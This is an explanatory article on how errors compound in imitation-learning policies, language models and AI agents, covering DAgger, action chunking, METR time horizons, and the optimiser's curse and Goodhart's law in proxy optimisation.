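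Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) on recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as outcomes. The training distribution consists of states the expert reached, but in deployment the policy's own actions affect which states it reaches. This causes covariate shift, because the distribution of states changes while the right action in a given state stays the same.

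### One mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. On the expert's states, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, and these probabilities average $\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, it may be in states that the expert never showed, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every step from $t$ to the end. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

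$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit is 10. If errors were independent and each spoiled only one step, the expected cost would be 0.1. The expected cost reaches 10 when all the mistakes fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at the start, and that mistake ruins all 100 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the policy never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9. In both cases, the policy would be 99.9% accurate when tested on new expert demonstrations.

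This limit grows more slowly than the rollout bound can, because the loss at each step is at most 1, while prediction errors can be arbitrarily large.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because an expert who rarely makes mistakes rarely shows how to recover from one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form, it works like this:

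1. The expert does the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. They run this policy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The researchers add the labelled states to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

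At the end, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

To see why this helps, imagine that the policy controls the first $t-1$ steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Now let the policy control one more step. Only the action at step $t$ is new, and the policy takes it in a state that it reached itself. If that action is wrong, it adds at most $u$ to the total cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Extending the policy's control one step at a time until it controls the whole run gives

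$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the policy's own states. With the same numbers as before, the limit is 0.1 if a mistake costs one step and 0.5 if it costs five. If the expert can't recover at all, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is 10 again.

DAgger is designed to produce a policy with a low error rate on the states it visits itself. Each new policy is the best fit to all the states collected so far. Ross and colleagues proved that, for a suitable loss and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy in the series does nearly as well on the states it visits as the best single policy does on the whole collection. Even that best policy may do poorly if the expert's behaviour is too complicated for the type of model.

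Counting disagreements with the expert can also be misleading when recovery is impossible. Once a car has gone over a cliff, no action can help. If the expert's label during the fall is always "straight ahead", a policy can easily learn to match it, and these matches lower its average error rate.

Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from a human player, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. The task was made easier because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so the program could keep driving after a fall. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it often got stuck right beside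 an obstacle, because it had no examples from that position. DAgger collected such examples and largely fixed the problem.

The gain from DAgger was smaller in a handwriting task, where a model read words one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter as an input. The model identified 83.6% of letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the rest is the image of the next letter.

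### When the length of the task stops mattering

The factor $T^2$ arises because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can spoil more steps. Both effects can disappear for discrete actions, such as moves in chess or words in a text. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit this finding to Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, who published it in 2024.

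Foster and his coauthors studied behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave the expert's action. Summed over a demonstration, it measures how probable the policy made the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore reduces the chance that the policy departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in the task. If that chance is 1% and failing the task lowers the total score by 1 point, the policy's expected score is at most 0.01 points below the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

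Keeping the chance of any mistake in 10,000 steps to 1% requires an error rate of about one in a million per step. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so if the same policy applies at every step, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The quadratic bound is still correct, because it assumes a fixed error rate per step as the task gets longer, while the newer result assumes a fixed number of demonstrations. The newer result also requires that the total penalty for failure doesn't grow with the task's length.

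### Continuous actions and two systems that look the same

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as angles and forces. If the expert turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.001, the policy has made a mistake by the earlier definition. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner gets closer to the expert's actions with more data, but its expected rate of exact matches stays at zero. With continuous actions, we therefore have to measure how far the policy is from the expert, and small distances can grow.

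Errors can provably grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. In one construction, the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. But over $T$ steps, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations can have an execution error at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

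The proof relies on two systems that a learner can't tell apart. With one choice of its free parameter, the core of their example is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{System A:}\quad & x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+0.75y_t+u_t, & y_{t+1}&=-0.75x_t+v_t\\ \text{System B:}\quad & x_{t+1}=-0.875x_t+0.75y_t+u_t, & y_{t+1}&=v_t\end{aligned}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the actions. Each system has its own expert, who brings both $x$ and $y$ to zero in one step.

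| System | Expert's $u$ | Expert's $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $-1.5x-0.75y$ | $0.75x$ |
| B | $0.875x-0.75y$ | $0$ |

Suppose every demonstration starts with $x=0$. Both experts then choose $u=-0.75y$ and $v=0$, and both systems go to zero and stay there. The recordings are identical, so the learner has no information about how to respond when $x$ isn't zero.

Near zero, a smooth policy that copies these recordings must be approximately $u=ax-0.75y$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.5+a$ in System A and by $a-0.875$ in System B. These two factors differ by 2.375, so whatever $a$ is, at least one of them is 1.1875 or more in absolute value. At that rate, an error of 0.001 in $x$ grows to nearly 1 in 40 steps.

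With no action applied, System A corrects itself. A positive $x$ makes $y$ negative, which pulls $x$ back down. The expert's $-0.75y$ term cancels that pull, which is harmless because the expert also subtracts $1.5x$. The imitator copies the cancellation but not the $-1.5x$ term.

A learner could fit the recordings of these simple systems exactly and never push $x$ away from zero. The full construction therefore adds a second region of starting states, where the expert must cancel a complicated function. The learner can only approximate that function, so it leaves a small error in $x$, which then grows.

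The result depends only on what the demonstrations contain, so it applies to every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone. Adding random noise to the policy's actions doesn't help if the noise is the same in every state. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the full system, execution error rose during training even as error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions eventually did better than the learned policies, because the system stayed stable.

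A learner can avoid exponential error growth in several ways. If it knows the system's equations, it can restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system. A policy with memory can compare its last few states and actions to identify which system it is in, then respond correctly. In this particular example, a policy whose randomness depends on the state can also work, by repeatedly choosing at random between the two possible corrections until one brings $x$ to zero, as can a deterministic policy that changes abruptly as $x$ gets smaller. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction.

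If the system is unstable without control, demonstrations alone may not be enough for any learner to keep errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed unstable systems with many state variables in which the error doubles at every step up to a fixed limit, even for policies with memory, randomness or abrupt changes.

These worst-case results show that a good score on the expert's data can't guarantee good control, but not how often such systems occur in real robotics.

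### Acting without looking, and practising with disturbances

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* why this can help, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback. In a stable system, error grows because of the policy's own wrong responses, so it has time to fade if the policy responds less often.

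A policy that controls System B as if it were System A multiplies $x$ by −2.375 at each step if it observes the state after every action. If it instead plans 20 actions at once, it starts with the same wrong correction, but the other 19 actions are zero because the first would have brought System A to zero. The error peaks at about 2.6 times its original size, then shrinks to about a quarter of its original size by the end of the plan, so the next plan starts from a smaller error.

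Zhang and colleagues proved that in a stable system, if a policy carries out its actions in long enough chunks, its error in execution is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, regardless of the length of the task. The policy must also stabilise the system it implicitly assumes, even if that differs from the real one. The chunks can be fairly short, because the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action doesn't give this protection.

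In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. The robot's built-in controller moved its hand to each requested position, so the system the policy controlled was stable. On a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the data by adding random noise to each of the expert's actions as the robot carries it out, while recording the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. In the two-system example, any push that made $x$ non-zero would reveal whether the expert's response was $-1.5x$ or $0.875x$.

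The noise doesn't have to explore every possible state, because it enters the system through the actions, as the policy's own mistakes do, and the system amplifies both in the same way. The noisy data therefore spread furthest in the directions in which mistakes would grow fastest. If the expert can stabilise the system and everything is smooth enough, the upper bound on the squared execution error grows only in proportion to $T$. The proof uses an equal mix of noisy and undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy that sees only noisy ones may learn the expert's normal path less accurately.

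Unlike DAgger, this method collects all its data before training and never runs a partly trained policy. On the simulated running robot, it performed about as well as DAgger. It failed when the training data recorded the noisy actions as if the expert had intended them.

### How much do compounding errors matter for real robots?

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that action chunking often helps for a different reason. Human demonstrators act partly from memory. Someone who pauses before inserting a part knows how long they have waited, but a policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. It may keep waiting or repeating the same alignment movement. Executing a longer chunk gets the policy past the ambiguous moment.

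To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from humans and from automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe. In all four simulated tasks, policies trained on human data did best when they carried out several actions at a time, while those trained on the automated experts did best when they took a new observation after every action or nearly every action. In one task, fitting a leg to a table, the researchers then gave the automated expert hidden plans and pauses of varying length, and policies again did better when they carried out several actions at a time.

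They used the same table task to test for the effect of compounding errors. If longer chunks helped mainly by limiting these errors, more training data should make long chunks less necessary, because a larger dataset covers more of the states a policy reaches by mistake. With 100 demonstrations from the automated expert without hidden behaviour, the best policy carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding errors did matter. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations shifted the results only slightly in favour of shorter chunks. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which a person chooses when to correct each failed run, also produced a slight shift. For the expert with hidden behaviour, the same corrections produced no noticeable shift.

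Compounding errors may still be harmful above 100 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues measured how these errors affect the best chunk length, and extra data and corrections could raise the success rate without changing that length. They tested only one task, and their policies generate actions with a diffusion model. The randomness of such policies depends on the state, so the strongest exponential result for stable systems doesn't apply to them.

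The findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped in the tool-hanging task even with an automated expert that had no memory. Zhang and colleagues trained on only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which Zeng and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the automated expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that discarding its failures may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on information the policy didn't have.

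A policy that receives more past frames has less need to carry out several actions before observing again. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden behaviour, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs on the table task. The best two-frame policy carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. Two real-world tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, showed the same pattern. With eight frames instead of two, the best number of actions between observations fell from eight to two and the success rate rose, though each rate came from only 20 trials.

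## Do errors compound in language models and AI agents?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a long answer is a rollout. An AI agent built on such a model also acts, for example by running a program, reading the output and deciding what to do next, so its mistakes can change its situation as well as its text.

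### The argument that long answers must fail

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed", where "autoregressive" means that a model's outputs become its inputs. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off every correct path. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

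$$(1-e)^n$$

The formula also applies to the steps of a task. With $e=0.01$, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training can reduce $e$, but the success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems satisfy its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that they can't be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

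How much errors compound depends heavily on how many of them the model repairs. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

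If a model repairs a fixed share of its errors, its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. A model that repairs nine in ten errors gets through 1,000 steps about as often as it would get through 100 with no repair. We therefore can't conclude from an exponential decline that a model never repairs its mistakes.

Reliable checks can remove the exponential decline. Suppose software tests verify the work after every ten steps, and the agent redoes any block that fails. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a block succeeds about 90% of the time, so the agent can finish a task of any length with about 11% more work. This works only if the tests catch every error and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

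Real models make fatal errors less often than once every thousand tokens. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave 24-step arithmetic problems to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before answering). The model wrote about 3,500 tokens per problem and got most of them right. At one fatal error per thousand tokens, it would have solved about 3% of them. Either the model makes errors far less often than that, or it corrects many of them along the way.

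### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Errors aren't independent if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn of a conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to plan anything or know any facts, so any failure had to come from carrying out the instructions.

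All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. An early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

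Models might get worse because the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of each conversation to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

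Larger models lasted many more turns, and the largest ones tested, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history. However, scale did not fix self-conditioning. The researchers suggest this is because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. If so, the problem differs from that of an imitation-learning policy in unfamiliar states, because the language model is continuing a familiar pattern.

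Reasoning fixed the problem in Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each answer, they were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely text, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their answers did not completely solve the problem.

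Self-conditioning makes a model less likely to get the next steps right after it has made a mistake, so it makes recovery harder when mistakes are repairable. It doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. The average error rate over a long conversation therefore overstates the risk of the first error, and using that average as $e$ in $(1-e)^n$ underestimates the chance of a flawless run.

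Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out any reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

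Adding numbers is much simpler than what agents normally do, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the classification was subjective and an agent may repeat a failed search only because it can't come up with a better one.

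### The same steps can be harder in a longer task

Zhao tested whether a model does equally well on the first part of a task when the whole task is longer. Each problem was a chain of calculations, $x_k=a_kx_{k-1}+b_k$, with the values of $a$ and $b$ given in two lists. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B solved each of 100 problems eight times at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

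The longer lists in the prompt added only 144 tokens but caused most of the harm on the first model. On the second model, they caused about half of the harm. The effect appeared even when no step depended on another. Given 24 separate sums, Qwen3-8B got all of them right 99.9% of the time, but with 48 sums its accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 points. Zhao cites other 2026 work in which combining independent sub-tasks also made each one less accurate.

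Part of what looks like compounding therefore isn't caused by earlier mistakes. A test that records only whether the whole task succeeded would not separate the two effects. Both were probably present in these experiments, because the second half of the long task went much worse than the first. If the second half had been as reliable as the first, the share of 48-step runs that were entirely correct would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Zhao asked for steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of $x_{24}$, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. In practice, someone would have to verify $x_{24}$ first.

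### A half-life for AI agents?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on tasks that mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different human completion times. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

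The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that these curves have a simple explanation. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. This is LeCun's formula with minutes as the steps. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, so $h$ is a half-life. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then the same for every agent:

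$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.32$$

METR measured 80% horizons shorter than this. The values below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relays METR's results for two OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
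| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The size of the gap depends on how the curve is fitted. Zhao selected and weighted the tasks in METR's public data differently, and the resulting fits imply ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5. The values in the table were published before METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting in March 2026.

A ratio below 0.32 means that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would predict. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Ord adopted this view in 2026. Zhao quotes him as writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate declines as a task goes on.

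Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because each task in the data has only one length and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier tasks, so the failure rate seems to decline with length even though it's constant within each task. Zhao proves that no curve of the type METR fits, however accurately measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within a task.

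There is good evidence that tasks of the same length do differ this much. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only about 1.6% of tasks. These differences also limit how much an agent can gain from retrying, since it fails some tasks every time.

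The time a task takes humans also measures difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, with its half-life of 137 minutes, its success rate should fall from 99% to 86% over that range.

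Repeated runs of the same task provide some information that the curve doesn't. If the failure rate were constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed as often as a single run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because the agent is exposed to two hours of risk either way. The horizon for succeeding in both of two runs would then be half the ordinary horizon. Zhao's median estimates instead imply about 70% and 76% of the ordinary horizon for the leading models in METR's two public datasets. Two short runs both succeed more often than one long run of the same total length, as we would expect if failures become more likely later in a task.

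But the same result would occur if the steps that a long task shares with a shorter one were harder in the long task, as some were in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. The estimates also depend on the choice of data. In the newer dataset, none of the ten leading models clearly departed from a constant rate when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. So we don't know whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays the same as it works through a real task.

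### Horizons of 27 hours

Whatever the shape of the curve, 50% horizons have grown quickly. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

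If we use a constant failure rate as a rough approximation, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 2.5% chance. This progress is compatible with the argument that errors compound, because that argument is about how success falls with task length at a given error rate and doesn't limit how low the rate can go. In $(1-e)^n$, halving $e$ roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step roughly doubles that length, and so does going from 99.5% to 99.75%, so Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

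Horizons seem to have grown partly because agents have become better at repairing their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which METR introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This contradicts the assumption that errors are permanent, although it doesn't show what share of them agents repair.

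Many uses need a success rate above 50%, and compounding still matters at higher success rates. With a constant failure rate, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to 8.7 hours at 80% and, by extrapolation, only about 23 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow similarly to those at 50% and 80%.

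### Work without checkable answers

An agent that writes software can run it, read the error message and try again. When nothing reports the error, the agent has to notice it on its own. At the 1% error rate in the first table, an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes with tests would succeed over 100 steps 90% of the time. If it repaired only half of them without tests, its success rate would be 61%. Nobody has measured these repair rates for real agents on long projects, but several results from 2026 suggest that agents are weaker at work that is hard to check.

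Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind and found that models are improving on them as well, though they still perform poorly on some. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

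In June, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that none of the public models METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI had needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

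The gap may be large for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of missing checks.

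These results also don't show how much of the weakness comes from compounding. A single early mistake, such as choosing the wrong measure of success, can ruin a project even if the agent carries out every later step correctly. To distinguish such cases from a gradual build-up of errors, evaluators would have to examine the work at several points. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. That is easy for arithmetic, but for open-ended research, expert reviewers would have to judge each intermediate stage, and they may disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

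## Why does optimising against a learned model lead to where it is wrong?

A model's errors can do damage without compounding over many steps if people use the model to choose between options. Suppose an engineer uses a learned model to predict the performance of a thousand designs and builds the one with the highest prediction. A design can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and often both are true of the winner.

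In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that we should expect to be disappointed by the winner even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average to zero. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $V_i$ its estimate, and $i^*$ the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]\;\ge\;\max_i\mathbb{E}[V_i]\;=\;\max_i\mu_i\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

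The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any particular option. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one.

The more options there are, the larger the average disappointment, meaning the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for equally good options whose estimates have independent bell-curve errors. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and about 2 with thirty. It is smaller when the options really differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart it is 0.54, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

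### A search that ends far from the data

The curse gets worse when the model is less accurate for some options than for others. Imagine 1,000 designs that all have a true value of 0. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 900 designs that resemble its training data, and 3 for the 100 that are unlike anything in it.

| | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of designs | 900 | 100 |
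| Standard deviation of the errors | 1 | 3 |
| Average score of the best-looking design | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| True value | 0 | 0 |

Only a tenth of the designs are far from the training data, but one of them wins in all but about one in 50,000 searches. The search therefore favours the group for which the model's predictions are least reliable, even though the model isn't biased towards that group. Wang and colleagues warn of the same effect in agents that plan with a world model.

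The engineer has lost nothing so far, because the designs are equally good. But suppose each near design is really worth 2 units more than each far one. The best-looking near design now scores about 5.2, which is usually still below the best-looking far design's 7.5, so the search picks a far design about 98% of the time. The engineer would do better to choose a near design at random.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how much true values vary. If the engineer expects true values to be spread around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ has errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjusted estimate is

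$$V\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau=1$, a near design's score of 3.2 shrinks to 1.6 and a far design's score of 7.5 shrinks to 0.75, so the near design ranks higher. Shrinking the scores works only if the engineer has a sensible prior and knows roughly how large the errors are. Both may be hard to judge far from the data.

### Selecting noise, or leaving the region where the proxy works

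In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, a score that people optimise in place of what they want.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, as in the optimiser's curse. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, an intervention changes that relation, and in the *adversarial* variant, people with other goals exploit the proxy.

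Extremal Goodhart can occur without noise in the data. Suppose $x$ units of fertiliser increase a harvest by $x-x^2/20$, and a farmer has tried amounts from 0 to 2. The straight line $0.9x$ fits those trials to within 0.05. A farmer who can afford 20 units and trusts the line will use all 20, expecting a gain of 18, and gain nothing. Following the line helps up to 10 units, where the gain peaks at 5, but each unit after that reduces the harvest.

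Noise alone can be much less harmful. If the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large for good and bad options, stronger selection keeps improving the result on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. When true values also follow a bell curve with the same variance as the noise, options that score 4 points above average are truly only 2 points above average, on average. More precise measurements would close this gap, but measuring the harvests more precisely wouldn't help the farmer who keeps fitting a straight line. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about selection on noise, and that any definition that includes it is very broad.

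### Heavy tails

Whether selection on noise is harmful depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error, accepting only options that scored above a rising threshold. If true values have no upper limit and the errors have light enough tails, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, this average returns to the average for all options.

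A learned model's score is the true value plus an error. When the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error and gives no information about the true value, because a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme term. With bell-curve errors, a high score is more likely to combine a fairly large error with a high true value.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a program draws $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The paper assumes that true values have an upper limit.

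| Errors | Average true value of the winner as $N$ grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Exponential tails | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy tails | Returns to the average, after any initial gain |
| Bell curve, with larger errors for worse options | Can fall below the average |

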